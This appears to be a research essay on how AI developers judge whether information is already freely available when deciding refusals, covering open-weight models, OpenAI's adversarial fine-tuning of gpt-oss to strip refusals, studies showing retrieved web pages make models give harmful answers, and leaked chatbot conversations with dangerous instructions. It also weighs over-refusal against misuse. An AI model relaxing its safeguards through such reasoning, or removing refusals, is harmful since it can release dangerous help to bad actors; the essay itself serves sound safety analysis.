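Which sources the developer admits at each review matters more than how often it holds one. If it only moves the cutoff date from 2021 to 2024, it admits three years of AI systems at once, and the baseline loosens in steps. This is much slower than the increase under a floating baseline, but it doesn't stop. On the scale from the previous section, suppose that each model may exceed the baseline by 1 and that the baseline resets to the worst existing system after every four releases. The first four models may score 11 and the next four 12. After twenty-four releases the level is 16, compared with 34 under a floating baseline and 11 under a permanently fixed one.

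The increase stops if the developer counts only changes that don't come from AI at each review. It would add the new textbooks and the cheaper equipment, remove sources that have disappeared, and leave out other companies' models and the text they produce. Somebody has to check which sources come from AI, and this gets harder as more people write with it. To keep results comparable, the developer could measure one model against both the old year and the new one, as statistical agencies do when they change the base year of a price index. Readers could then see from the two figures if uplift had fallen, say from 10 to 6, only because the year had changed.

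## Deciding whether open-weight models count as available

Under a floating baseline, an open-weight model counts as available from the day its developer posts the weights. But the freely available standard concerns what a person could readily get, and someone who downloads a file of several hundred gigabytes still has to run the model to get an answer.

### What a person needs besides the weights

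In *Beyond Release*, Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues (2025) distinguish between making a model available and making it accessible. Publishing the weights makes it available, but how accessible it is depends on money and hardware, software people can operate, and how useful the model is for their purpose. For the freely available standard, this means a person has to know that a suitable model exists, have the hardware to run it or find a company that hosts it, have the skill to get it working, and receive an answer good enough to use.

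It is hard to know which model to use. By mid-2025, Hugging Face hosted more than 200,000 text-generation models, according to *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025). But the famous ones are easy to find. People and automated systems download OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b more than 3 million times a month, according to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, although one user can account for many downloads.

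Hardware is a serious obstacle for the largest models. In early 2025, running Meta's Llama 3.1 405B on your own machines required at least eight specialised Nvidia processors, which cost about $200,000, not including servers. Solaiman and colleagues put the equivalent figure for DeepSeek v3 at $256,000. A much smaller version of DeepSeek's R1 could run on a personal computer, though with some loss of ability.

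Most people would pay a company to host the model rather than buy the hardware to run it. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, compared prices in its July 2026 report *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* A simulated cyberattack using 100 million tokens cost roughly $85 with Anthropic's Opus 4.5 or 4.6. At the developers' advertised prices, the same run cost about $46 with GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.AI, and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. But a host can refuse requests and watch accounts just as OpenAI can with ChatGPT, so the cheap way to use a large open model is often monitored. Hosts may also serve a degraded version of the model, a possibility that *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, raises about tests of Chinese models.

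Removing a downloaded model's built-in refusals takes some skill. Tse and colleagues sort potential users into ordinary users, skilled developers, professional teams, and well-resourced actors with means comparable to a developer's. They point out that ordinary users don't need to alter anything, because a professional team can publish an altered copy for them. Thousands of such altered text models already exist, according to *Open Technical Problems*. One skilled group can therefore remove the refusals for everybody, at least for models small enough for others to run. Sometimes nobody has to alter the model. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found that GLM-5.2's safeguards allowed help with developing software exploits and blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than those of the US models it was compared with.

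Suppose 100 beginners want to know about the unpublished flaw in the new lock, and an open model can explain it. Sixty have heard of the model, 30 of those find a host or a suitable computer, 20 get a reply, and 12 get one that is correct and clear enough to use. Although the weights are available to all 100, the explanation is readily available to only 12. A burglar who has already chosen a house is more likely to be among the 12 than somebody who is merely curious, because he will try harder. Persistence helps less with the last step, because a beginner may not be able to tell a wrong answer from a right one.

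The assessor therefore has to decide whose access matters. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, recommends that evaluators define the adversary by six attributes before testing: technical sophistication, prior knowledge of the field, organisational capacity, infrastructure, money and time. A student with a free weekend and a criminal group with a year and a budget have different baselines, even though the same files are online for both.

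### OpenAI's worst-case study of gpt-oss

The study OpenAI ran before releasing gpt-oss in August 2025 is the most detailed public attempt to compare a new open model with what people could already get. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) objected that developers of open models usually report how often the released version refuses unsafe requests, even though attackers will modify that version. They therefore asked how capable attackers could make gpt-oss, and whether it would then exceed existing models.

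To estimate the worst case, the team used OpenAI's own training methods to stop the larger model, gpt-oss-120b, from refusing, and then to make it as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity. The team assumed an attacker with technical expertise, good training infrastructure and perhaps millions of dollars for computing, but without the ability to build such a model from scratch. OpenAI did not release the altered versions.

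The team compared the results with those of three Chinese open-weight models, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking. It also tested Perplexity's Deep Research product as a rough guide to what DeepSeek's model could do with web browsing. The main closed model was o3, which OpenAI had judged to be below its High threshold in both areas. For biology, the team used a version of o3 without refusals to represent the most an attacker could extract by bypassing its safeguards.

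In biology, the altered gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on a test of tacit knowledge, the practical know-how that rarely appears in print, but scored lower on the other three main tests. It did about as well as Kimi K2 on tacit knowledge and slightly better than DeepSeek R1-0528 at finding errors in laboratory protocols, where it still fell short of human experts. On long written answers about biological threats, its scores differed from those of all three open rivals by no more than the noise. It clearly beat them on a new troubleshooting test, for which experts wrote up protocols they had used themselves that were not available online. In four further tests with SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, it performed about as well as o3 on average and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1-0528 with browsing. SecureBio finished its analysis before Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking came out.

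The troubleshooting test matters most for the freely available standard because it is the closest of these tests to the unpublished flaw in the lock. When the answers were not online, gpt-oss could do more than the other open models, even before the extra training.

The cybersecurity training, which used 264 puzzles from security competitions, achieved little. Every version of gpt-oss scored below o3 on every test, and none of the models, including o3, could complete any of five simulated network attacks without hints. Other ways of drawing out more ability added at most four percentage points. The team estimated that the model would need 367 attempts at each puzzle to solve 75% of the professional-level ones. That is feasible in private but would probably deter someone trying to attack a live system without being detected. AISI's 2026 tests show that these results no longer describe open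 models.

Wallace and colleagues concluded that gpt-oss might add a small amount of new biological capability but did not significantly advance the frontier. That finding contributed to OpenAI's decision to release the model.

The comparison was uneven because the rival open models did not receive the adversarial training that gpt-oss received. Suppose a rival scores 40 as released and would score 46 after the same training, while the altered gpt-oss scores 45. The comparison would show gpt-oss adding 5 points, when an attacker with the same resources could already have got 1 point more from the rival. This bias exaggerates the added risk of gpt-oss, which makes the finding of a small increase more convincing. The team acknowledged that it was underestimating its rivals' worst case, but this also makes the existing open models look safer than they are, so the total risk is harder to judge.

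Another error may have the opposite effect. The team said it might not have reached the model's maximum ability, because its training data were limited and its tools fairly simple. A better-equipped attacker could get more from gpt-oss, and presumably from the rivals too, so the effect on the comparison is hard to predict. But in absolute terms, gpt-oss may be closer to the High threshold than it appeared.

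OpenAI used two baselines in this study. The High threshold in biology is measured against the tools of 2021, while the comparison with Kimi K2 and the others uses a floating baseline. The team explained that it emphasized differences from existing technology more than in earlier releases because OpenAI could do little to intervene after publishing the weights. This reasoning is open to question, since the inability to undo a release is at least as good a reason to look hard at total risk. The team itself warned that a series of open releases could push the frontier to high or critical levels without any single large step.

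Another developer also cannot cite the altered model's scores as evidence of what the public already has. Those scores describe what a rich and skilled adversary might achieve, which is the right thing to know before releasing weights. A novice's baseline should be based on what people can get from the released model or from published altered copies.

### How far open models lag behind closed ones

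Researchers usually measure how far open models lag behind closed ones as the time between a closed model's release and the release of an open model that performs equally well. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, estimates that the best open-weight models have lagged the closed frontier by an average of four months since January 2026. It published the estimate on 29 May, based on an index that combines many tests. In *How far behind is open-source AI?*, yaroslavvb (2026) used a different index in June and got a lag of 3.4 months for GLM-5.2.

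Open models are further behind closed ones than a four-month lag suggests. Epoch AI puts the average gap at 8 points on its index, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart. Closed models improve in jumps, so an open model can match a four-month-old closed model while the newest one is well ahead. For a refusal, though, the relevant measure is the time open models take to catch up, because the refusal concerns something a closed model could do at a known date.

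The lag for any single model is also uncertain. Epoch AI's range for Kimi K2.6, released in April 2026, is 148 to 159 points. That range includes the scores of both GPT-5, released the previous August, and GPT-5.5, released three days after Kimi K2.6, although some of the uncertainty probably affects all the scores alike. *How far behind are open models* suggests that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two compared with private ones, which would turn a four-month lag into nearly eight months.

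On cybersecurity, AISI found that two Chinese models lagged the best closed models by 4 to 7 months, down from the 6 to 10 months it had measured through most of 2025. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 performed like the best closed models from four months earlier, and DeepSeek V4-Pro like one from five months earlier. In a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network, which AISI estimated would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, a model almost seven months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than a closed model that was not at the frontier even when it came out seven months earlier. AISI considers the simulated attacks weaker evidence than the short tasks because it has fewer of them.

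AISI warns against using these figures to judge other abilities, and CAISI's work supports the warning. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 matched a closed model from about six months earlier overall and one from four months earlier on cybersecurity. CAISI (2026) had also placed DeepSeek V4-Pro about eight months behind the frontier on general ability, three months further back than AISI placed it on short cybersecurity tasks.

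More recent estimates are a little longer. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* listed a lag of 6 to 7 months in cybersecurity for GLM-5.3, then the best open model on Epoch's measure. A September report found a lag of about 7 months on a test of reasoning from photographs of furniture assembly. Epoch AI and AISI use different tests, so these estimates don't establish that the cybersecurity gap has widened since July. It may have widened, because AISI had cautioned that open models might not soon match the large jump that two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made in April. Also in July, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found Kimi K3 significantly below the most recent frontier models.

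### When a refusal made in January expires

Suppose a hosted model can first explain the lock flaw on 1 January, when no book, web page or other model explains it. The developer trains its model to refuse because the answer isn't available elsewhere. Under a floating baseline that includes open models, this justification lasts only until an open model can give the same explanation. The table applies each lag to 1 January.

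| Estimate | What it covers | Lag | January refusal loses its justification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General ability, average | 4 months | May |
| CAISI, May 2026 | General ability, DeepSeek V4-Pro | About 8 months | September |
| AISI, July 2026 | Cybersecurity, two models | 4 to 7 months | May to August |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Cybersecurity, GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months | July or August |

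By Epoch AI's and AISI's figures, the refusal stops being justified between May and August. If the model must also run on an ordinary computer, the refusal would remain justified a little longer, until the following January at the latest, because Epoch AI estimated in August 2025 that models small enough for consumer hardware match frontier performance within a year or less. Under a 2021 baseline or California's wording, the refusal would not lose its justification on these grounds.

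These dates are forecasts of when somebody should check. An open model with the same overall score may be worse at the particular task, as the differences between the gpt-oss tests show. If the developer relaxes its refusal in May because the average lag is four months, it may release the explanation before any open model can give it.

A refusal can still be useful if it delays access by only a few months. AISI describes the lag as time for defenders with access to the best closed systems to prepare before similar abilities spread without safeguards. But the time is short. In late October, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned security fixes for Firefox, which were public but had not yet reached users, into working exploits for six releases at roughly $1,000 each. Software companies can respond by shipping fixes sooner. Four months would help much less with defences against a biological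 threat, which take far longer to build.

It is also hard to justify the budget for a filter that takes until March to build and is no longer warranted in May. A developer that expects the open release may never build the filter, and the ability is then released without protection four to seven months early.

### The case for counting open models and the case against

The argument for counting them is that refusals mainly affect honest users. If a popular open model answers a question well, a hosted model that refuses turns away the locksmith, the student and the security engineer, while anyone determined to misuse the answer goes to the open model. The hosted model's provider could have noticed that person's suspicious behaviour, but nobody may be watching the open model. Honest users also have good reasons to want this help. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's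 agents broke into its systems in July 2026, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. The same article quotes a critic who considers the benefit to defenders overstated, since a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital can't.

The argument that a hosted model's refusal stops "nobody determined" is good when all four conditions of access hold for ordinary people. It is much weaker when the open model needs a $200,000 machine, or when the only cheap host also refuses the question. In those cases the hosted model's refusal does stop some people, and whether the claim holds depends on how many determined people lack the money or skill.

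Open models' uneven abilities are another reason for doubt. GLM-5.2 came close to the frontier on short cybersecurity tasks, but an assessor who cites that result to claim "open models can already do this" may be wrong about long attacks and biology. Developers would need to test the open model on the exact ability in question, and they have little incentive to test it rigorously when a high estimate of its ability lets them relax their own safeguards.

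The most serious objection is that one company's release sets the floating baseline for everyone. Özcan and colleagues observe that a company can publish, with minimal evaluation, a model that another company considers too dangerous to release openly. The company that sets the baseline also changes quickly. GLM-5.2 was the strongest open model in cybersecurity when AISI tested it. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that Kimi K3 passed it within weeks, and by October GLM-5.3 led Epoch AI's cybersecurity index.

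The weight of these arguments depends on the decision. When a developer is deciding whether to answer a single request on a subject with limited potential for harm, such as an ordinary lock, the main consideration is the burden on honest users, and the developer can reasonably count an open model as available if people can easily reach it through a popular host. That burden is irrelevant when testing a model against a capability threshold, because testing doesn't involve refusing anyone. When a developer is deciding how strong safeguards should be, an open model is relevant evidence, but it supports weakening them only to the extent that the people they would stop can use the open model instead.

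### What the 2026 proposals say about baselines

The 2026 proposals for managing open-weight risk mostly address developers who are about to publish weights. Tse and colleagues recommend comparing such a model with existing tools and proprietary models, and say that it adds minimal risk if it only repeats what is already cheap and accessible elsewhere. They also note that most current evaluations don't make this comparison systematically. Z.AI, which makes the GLM models, co-wrote the framework with the Chinese organisation Concordia AI, so it has a commercial interest in how the framework judges risk.

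Their framework bases how much evaluation an open model needs on how it compares with the most capable closed models. Open models that exceed them should get the most intensive evaluation, including outside audits, while those well below need only lighter measures. The baseline therefore rises as closed companies release more capable models. An open model with a given level of ability might call for an outside audit in January and only a simple evaluation a year later, even though it would help an attacker just as much.

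Tse and colleagues limit this effect in several ways. They keep red lines, outcomes that no release may make possible. They say that a capability should count as dangerous at a lower level in an open model than in a hosted one, because nobody can control who uses the open model. They also want developers to review periodically whether the combined effect of many releases has shifted the appropriate threshold. The framework has no rule for cases where the comparison with the frontier supports light checks but the cumulative review supports strict ones.

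Comparing an open model with proprietary models can also understate the risk it adds. On the scale used earlier, a hosted model might have an ability of 10 but give a determined outsider only 6 because of its safeguards. If an open developer compares raw abilities, it can publish a model at 10 and report no added risk, although outsiders could previously get only 6. The hosted developer can then cite the open model as a reason to drop its safeguards. Each developer has followed its own rule, but the level available to outsiders has risen from 6 to 10. The OpenAI team's use of o3 without refusals could mislead in the same way if somebody read it as a measure of what the public could already get. To avoid this mistake, the open developer would have to compare its model with what outsiders can get from hosted models while the safeguards are in place.

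*Open Technical Problems* calls for evaluators to test how models behave after tampering, because tests of the released version miss the changes that users can make. Zhang adds that marginal-risk comparisons need shared baselines, which are often difficult to establish, and likens specifying the adversary in advance to preregistering a medical trial.

The same discipline would suit a hosted developer that wants to count an open model as available. Its record could state which model and version it tested, on what date, through which host, and what kind of user it had in mind. The date matters because access can come in stages. Z.AI gave GLM-5.3 first to vetted security partners, then to a wider group, and published the weights only after it had finished its safety evaluations. Until then, some outsiders had used the model but the public could not.

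## Deciding whether an AI search answer counts as a public source

AI search answers, which language models write in reply to search queries, are much easier to reach than most open-weight models. An open-weight model takes some effort to find and run, but someone who types a question into Google may get a language model's answer without choosing to. These answers appear where search engines used to list other people's pages, and they usually link to such pages, so a developer setting a baseline can easily mistake the answer for the pages.

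### From a search query to an answer with links

The best-studied example is Google's AI Overview, a summary written by a custom version of Google's Gemini model and shown above the ordinary results for some searches. Google reports that more than 2 billion people see these summaries (Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery, *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, 2026).

The model first turns the query into several related searches, a step Google calls "query fan-out" in its guidance for website owners. For "how do I pick a pin-tumbler lock?", these might cover turning tools, the order in which the pins catch, and practice locks. Google's ranking systems then retrieve pages from its search index, and the model writes a reply using the question and text from those pages. Engineers call this method retrieval-augmented generation. The model can also draw on what it learned in training, so a sentence in the reply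 can come from there instead of the retrieved pages.

Google then shows links to pages that it says support the information in the response. According to Google's *AI features and your website*, its models look for more supporting pages while writing. A link may therefore lead to a page the model found to back up a sentence rather than the page the sentence came from. Xu and colleagues found a median of eight links per Overview. On average, 29.8% of the linked sites did not appear on the first page of ordinary results for the same search.

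Older search snippets copied a sentence or two from a web page, so the page was clearly the source. In an Overview, Gemini writes new wording. Gemini also appears to fit the definition of a foundation model in California's SB 53, so under that law an Overview could not make information public, although a page it links to could.

### Checking the links one claim at a time

A developer who wants to cite an AI search answer as evidence that something is freely available should open the answer's links and check each claim against the linked pages.

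If a page linked in an AI search answer states the information in similar form, the page is the source. The developer can ask whether its baseline includes that page, as it would for a page found any other way.

If the answer contains correct information that the linked pages lack, and a further search finds no other page with it, the model is the only source. That information belongs only in a floating baseline. The same applies when several pages each contain one fact and only the answer combines them into usable instructions.

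If an answer's links don't support a claim and nobody has checked it further, the developer has no evidence that the information is public. It may be on a page that the answer didn't link to, or the model may have made it up. More searching could find a page that supports the claim, and an expert could establish whether it is true.

An ordinary lock-picking request is an easy case. Suppose an AI search answer describes turning the cylinder lightly and lifting the pins one at a time, and links to a hobby club's page that gives the same steps. The club's page is the public source, as it would have been before AI search existed, so a hosted model can explain lock-picking too.

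Suppose an AI search answer about the unpublished flaw in the new lock makes ten claims. Seven describe how the lock works, and the manufacturer's brochure states all of them. Two explain where the flaw is and how to exploit it. A locksmith confirms that the method works, but the linked pages don't mention a flaw, so the model is the only source for those two. The last claim is that the manufacturer has recalled the lock, but its link leads to a story about a different lock, so it is no evidence of anything public. Seven of the ten claims pass, but the two that would help a burglar do not. A developer who judged the whole answer by its links or by the share of claims that pass would wrongly treat those two as public.

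The check also depends on which links the developer records and when. *If I Had to Buy Just ONE* (2026), an audit of AI product recommendations, found that AI Overviews showed an average of 5.8 linked pages in the text and 7.2 in a separate panel. The sources changed when the auditors repeated a request. In Gemini's answers, a median of 39% of the text had a citation attached. The rest may still be accurate and well sourced, but readers have no link to check it against.

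### How often the linked pages support the answer

Xu and colleagues published the largest check of this kind in the proceedings of the 2026 Internet Measurement Conference. They split 7,491 Overviews into 98,020 claims and used another language model to compare each claim with the text of every page its Overview cited. The pages supported 89.0% of the claims. Another 7.0% appeared on none of the cited pages, 2.7% contradicted a cited page, and for 1.4% the cited pages disagreed with one another. Two people reviewed 100 of the model's verdicts and agreed with 98.

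The true share of unsupported claims is probably below 11%. The researchers' software did not read videos or social media posts, and some weather pages changed before it could read them. If the missing videos and posts supported every doubtful claim in the Overviews that cited them, the unsupported share would fall to about 5.3%. The missing videos matter for practical subjects like lock-picking, where the best source is often a video. YouTube was the site Overviews cited most.

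Even so, only 41.9% of the Overviews had support for every claim, so a developer who opened all the links would find at least one unsupported claim in more than half of the Overviews.

*Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) found much weaker support in medical answers. Its 3,474 Overviews contained 12,175 statements with a direct citation that could be checked, and an automated checker judged that the cited text supported only 47.1% of them. Another 4,996 factual statements had no citation. In Xu and colleagues' sample, however, the cited pages supported 94.8% of claims about health.

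Much of the difference may come from what each group counted as support. Xu and colleagues accepted a claim if any page cited in the Overview supported it, whereas the medical audit checked statements against the citations attached to them. The groups also used different questions and checkers. The looser rule is the right one for deciding whether information is public, because it doesn't matter which of the eight links leads to it. The stricter figure is closer to what a reader would experience when opening one link to check one sentence.

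Neither figure shows who wrote the linked pages. *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* (2026), a survey of research on AI search, cites a study in which a detector labelled as AI-generated about 16% of the pages it could classify.

### Whether models refuse less when they can search

An unsupported claim about a lock's recall is just a mistake. The problem is more serious if search leads a model to give dangerous help it would otherwise refuse, because the links in the answer make that help look publicly available.

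*Safety Degradation in AI Agents* (2025) found that models refused less and gave more harmful and biased answers once they could retrieve documents, even when developers had trained them carefully for safety. Most of the change seemed to come from having retrieved text at all, and the number and accuracy of the documents did not explain it. The tests covered only English and short interactions.

Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026), in *Relevance as a Vulnerability*, measured the effect on eight open-weight models with 320 harmful requests. The share of harmful answers rose from 28.7% without a web page to 47.1% when the model fetched a page on the same subject. Pages on unrelated subjects made almost no difference. Pages that warned against the harmful act also made most of the models more compliant, and those answers often included harmful details that the model had supplied itself and that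 were not on the page. By the test above, only the model is the source of such details, even though the answer refers to a real and responsible web page.

The effect was much smaller in most of the commercial models that Nawal and colleagues tested. On a five-point scale of harmfulness, cautionary pages raised the average by less than 0.1 for GPT-4, o4-mini and Claude Sonnet, but by 0.39 and 0.61 for two versions of Gemini. These were standalone models given pages the researchers had chosen, whereas a finished search product has other protections. Google says it holds back Overviews on dangerous topics, although Xu and colleagues point out that it doesn't publish the criteria. The figures therefore don't measure how often AI Overviews give dangerous help.

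In *RAG-Safety-Bench* (2026), models gave harmful answers most often when a retrieved document contained the answer, even when the document came from a relatively safe source such as Wikipedia. In that case the information was already public. When the documents were on topic but lacked the answer, some models still gave harmful answers more often than usual, while others returned to their normal rate. A developer can't tell from the search answer alone which case applies.

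### What courts and lawmakers have decided

No court decision, statute or published company policy appears to settle whether an AI search answer is a public source. SB 53 comes closest because it excludes foundation models as sources, but it doesn't mention search. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* could support treating AI search answers as public sources, because its lowest risk tier mentions search engines without specifying whether their AI answers count.

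The closest court decision is about whether an AI Overview is Google's own speech. On 28 May 2026, a regional court in Munich granted an interim injunction to a publishing house that an Overview had wrongly linked to subscription scams (Vetrugno, 2026, *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*). German case law protects search engines from direct liability for listing other people's pages, but the court held that this protection did not cover the Overviews because they were Google's own statements. The judges also relied on the fact that the Overviews made claims found in none of the sources, according to PPC Land's *Google loses host privilege for AI Overviews on three grounds in Munich* (2026).

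Google argued that users could check the links and knew not to trust AI blindly. The judges rejected this and called the Overview "a self-contained statement with independently comprehensible content", as ABP Live's *German Court Holds Google Responsible For Fake AI Responses* reports. Google said it would appeal. It also told The Decoder that it designs Overviews to "reflect" information that already exists on the web. If they always did, every Overview would have a page as its source, and there would be little need to decide whether the Overview itself counts. The ruling treats the Overview as a publication by Google, which supports checking the pages instead, but it concerns liability for false statements and doesn't bind anyone setting a baseline for dangerous information.

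The American court cases so far have been about lost website traffic. Rao (2026) reports in *Are AI Overviews killing websites?* that a federal judge sided with Google in lawsuits by the education company Chegg and by Penske Media, which publishes *Rolling Stone*. Those were competition claims, and the decision gives no guidance on what counts as publicly available.

### The case for counting the summary

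Freely available information is supposed to mean what an ordinary person could readily get, and many people now see an AI summary first. Pew Research Center's *A majority of Americans say they read AI summaries* (2026) reports that 60% of US adults surveyed in February 2026 said they read AI summaries at the top of search results.

Researchers who recorded searches got very different figures for how often Overviews appear. Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*, used a month of browsing data from 900 US adults on an Ipsos online panel, recruited from a sample of addresses meant to make the panel as representative as possible. Agarwal and Sen (2026), in *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, ran a randomised experiment with 1,065 US users of desktop Chrome. Xu and colleagues sent Google each day's trending queries.

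| Study | Searches | Period | Share with an AI Overview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chapekis and colleagues | Everyday searches by the panel | March 2025 | 18% |
| Agarwal and Sen | Everyday searches by participants | January–February 2026 | About 42% |
| Xu and colleagues | 55,393 trending queries | March–April 2026 | 13.7% |
| Xu and colleagues | The 535 of those queries that began with "how" | March–April 2026 | 84.3% |

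The trending queries produced the lowest figure partly because about half of them concerned sports, and many were names or short phrases. The figure for "how" questions is more relevant here, since people who want instructions tend to ask them. If Google suppresses Overviews on dangerous subjects, as it claims, that figure would overstate how often they appear for those subjects.

Chapekis and colleagues found that users clicked one of the first three cited links in about 1% of visits to search pages with an AI Overview. Users clicked an ordinary result in 8% of those visits, compared with 15% when there was no Overview. They ended their browsing session on 26% of pages with an Overview and 16% of pages without one. These differences remained after the researchers controlled for query wording and each user's habits, but the data were observational, and people may be asking different things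 when an Overview appears.

Agarwal and Sen used a browser extension to hide AI Overviews from a random group of users for two weeks. On searches that triggered an Overview, users who could see it clicked 0.38 ordinary results per search and users who couldn't clicked 0.61, so the Overview reduced clicks by 38%. In a later article, Agarwal and Sen put the reduction at 39.8% and found that links inside Overviews accounted for only about 8% of all clicks.

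On this evidence, a baseline without AI summaries doesn't match the search page many people now see. Leaving the summaries out also complicates any experiment whose control group uses ordinary search. When a hosted model refuses to repeat what Google shows at the top of the page, the refusal mostly annoys honest users.

However, users in the experiment who lost their AI Overviews reported that finding information was just as easy and the results just as good. If so, the summaries saved some clicks but gave people access to little new information, and a baseline made up of the linked pages loses little by excluding them. These were self-reports about searches in general, though, and the result might differ for a beginner trying to follow technical instructions spread over several pages.

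### The case against, and where it applies

Counting the summary as a public source lets one company's mistake set the standard for the others. Suppose the careful developers all have models at 10 on the scale used earlier, and a search product gives an answer at 14 for one week because its safeguards fail. Another developer tests the search product that week, records the answer as freely available, and releases a model at 14. The search company fixes its product the following Monday, after the other model is already out. Google could also cite its own Overviews as evidence that a new Gemini model adds nothing beyond what is freely available.

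As with any hosted model, the provider can correct the answer, and the baseline can then return to its earlier level if developers check again. If a developer finds a dangerous answer that no linked page supports, reporting it to the search company and repeating the search a few weeks later is better than copying it.

Much of the disagreement is over what "readily" means. An AI search may find a page that has been online for years on a site nobody visits, and explain it in plain language. The information was already public, but it is now much easier to get. A developer deciding whether to answer a single request can therefore reasonably treat the page as readily available, provided it contains the information. An AI search answer that no source supports is a much weaker reason to respond, and it should not be enough for dangerous subjects.

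When a developer tests a model against a capability threshold, the baseline should include the pages that an AI search answer links to, but not the answer's summary of them. Finding and explaining obscure pages is part of what the test should measure, and including the summaries would subtract that ability from the new model's score because another model already has it.

When choosing safeguards, a developer can fairly consider that a search product already gives anyone the same help, as long as the product still does so on the day of the decision. The developer should record the query, date, full answer and all links, and repeat the search several times, because an answer that appears once in ten attempts helps a would-be attacker much less than one that appears every time.

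## Checking whether a web page was itself written by AI

A model may have written a web page that an AI search answer links to. If a developer's baseline excludes AI systems, relying on such a page would mean counting a model's answer as a public source. The developer therefore needs to check where the page's information came from, as well as whether the information is on the page.

### How one answer becomes three sources

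Suppose that on 3 March a user asks a hosted model about the unpublished flaw in the new lock, the model's safeguards fail, and it explains how to exploit the flaw. The user publishes the conversation as a web page with the "share" button and posts the link on a lock-picking forum. In April a site that publishes machine-written articles runs a reworded version. Search engines index both pages. By June, anyone who types the question into a search engine gets an AI answer that sets out the steps and links to the article.

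In July a reviewer at a second company has to decide whether its model may explain the flaw. She follows the link in the AI search answer to a page that gives the steps in nearly the same words. She also finds the shared conversation and a blog post that copied it, and records three public sources. All three derive from the 3 March answer, and no person worked out the method or tested it on a lock. The second company's model starts explaining the flaw, its users post the explanation, and the next reviewer finds even more sources.

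The same thing happens, harmlessly, when the question is how to pick an ordinary pin-tumbler lock. The hobby club's page was online before any of the AI-written ones, so the reviewer could exclude those and reach the same decision. The chain affects a baseline only when no human-written source came before the AI-written pages.

Journalists and researchers have documented AI-written pages being posted, indexed and retrieved. Nobody appears to have documented a developer relaxing a refusal because of such a page, so that last step is still a conjecture.

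### Shared conversations in search results

In the summer of 2025, ChatGPT users could choose to let search engines find conversations they had shared. *OpenAI will no longer let ChatGPT conversations be discoverable on Google* (Morris, 2025) reported that Fast Company found thousands of these conversations on Google and that OpenAI then removed the option. Dane Stuckey, OpenAI's chief information security officer, said the feature gave people "too many opportunities" to share things by accident, and that the company was working to get the pages out of search results. The early counts were too low, as a researcher collected nearly 100,000 of the conversations, according to 404 Media's *Nearly 100,000 ChatGPT Conversations Were Searchable on Google*.

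Nolan (2025), in *Thousands of private user conversations with Elon Musk's Grok AI chatbot*, reported that search engines had indexed more than 370,000 conversations with Grok, the chatbot made by Musk's company xAI. Grok's share button didn't warn users that this could happen. In one conversation Grok told a user how to make a Class A drug, the most tightly controlled category in British law, and in another it gave detailed instructions for assassinating Musk. These are cases of a model's dangerous answers becoming ordinary web pages, but Nolan doesn't compare the instructions with what was already in print, so it's unclear whether they made anything newly available.

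The problem came back in July 2026 with Anthropic's Claude. Anthropic said that nobody could discover a shared link unless a user chose to pass it on. According to Axios' *Users' Claude creations are showing up in Google search* (2026), it also said that a conversation became searchable only after someone posted the link where a search engine could see it, such as a forum. Search Engine Journal's *Indexed Claude Chats Show Why Disallow Is Not Noindex* found that Anthropic had marked the pages with an instruction not to list them, but had also blocked Google's crawler from opening them, so the crawler never read the instruction.

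Copies of such pages remain online after they are removed from search results. Nolan (2026) found in *A trove of users’ seemingly private conversations with Anthropic’s Claude AI chatbot* that many of the Claude links still worked after disappearing from Google. Digital Digging's *ChatGPT Confessions gone?* (2025) counted 110,000 ChatGPT conversations in the Wayback Machine, the Internet Archive's collection of old web pages, after OpenAI had cleared nearly 50,000 from Google.

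### How much of the web AI has written

Shared conversations are a small part of the problem and easy to recognise, but AI-written articles are harder to spot. Researchers estimate how many articles AI has written by running large samples of pages through detectors, programs that look for wording typical of language models.

The most careful estimate, from Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, is that about 24% of web pages in August 2026 contained text that AI had written or edited. The share had been growing by 8.1 percentage points a year since January 2025. The researchers used 5.1 million pages, covering January 2019 to August 2026, from Common Crawl, a public archive that copies part of the web about once a month. They ran one detector on every page and a second on the English ones, then corrected for the detectors' errors. To estimate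 false alarms, they assumed that AI had written almost nothing on the web before 2022, so nearly every flag on those older pages was a mistake. They used labelled samples of AI text to estimate how much the detectors missed.

In *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026) used one of the same detectors, but it flagged only 10% of English pages in July 2026. They did not correct this share for detector errors. They also seem to have set the detector to flag fewer pages, since it flagged about 1% of their .com pages from 2021, compared with 4.5% of the English-only pages that Visokay and colleagues sampled from before 2022. Among pages published after ChatGPT's release, the detector flagged over a third. That figure probably comes from a small part of the sample, since only 10% to 15% of the pages carry a publication date in their code, according to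 Pew Research Center's description of the method.

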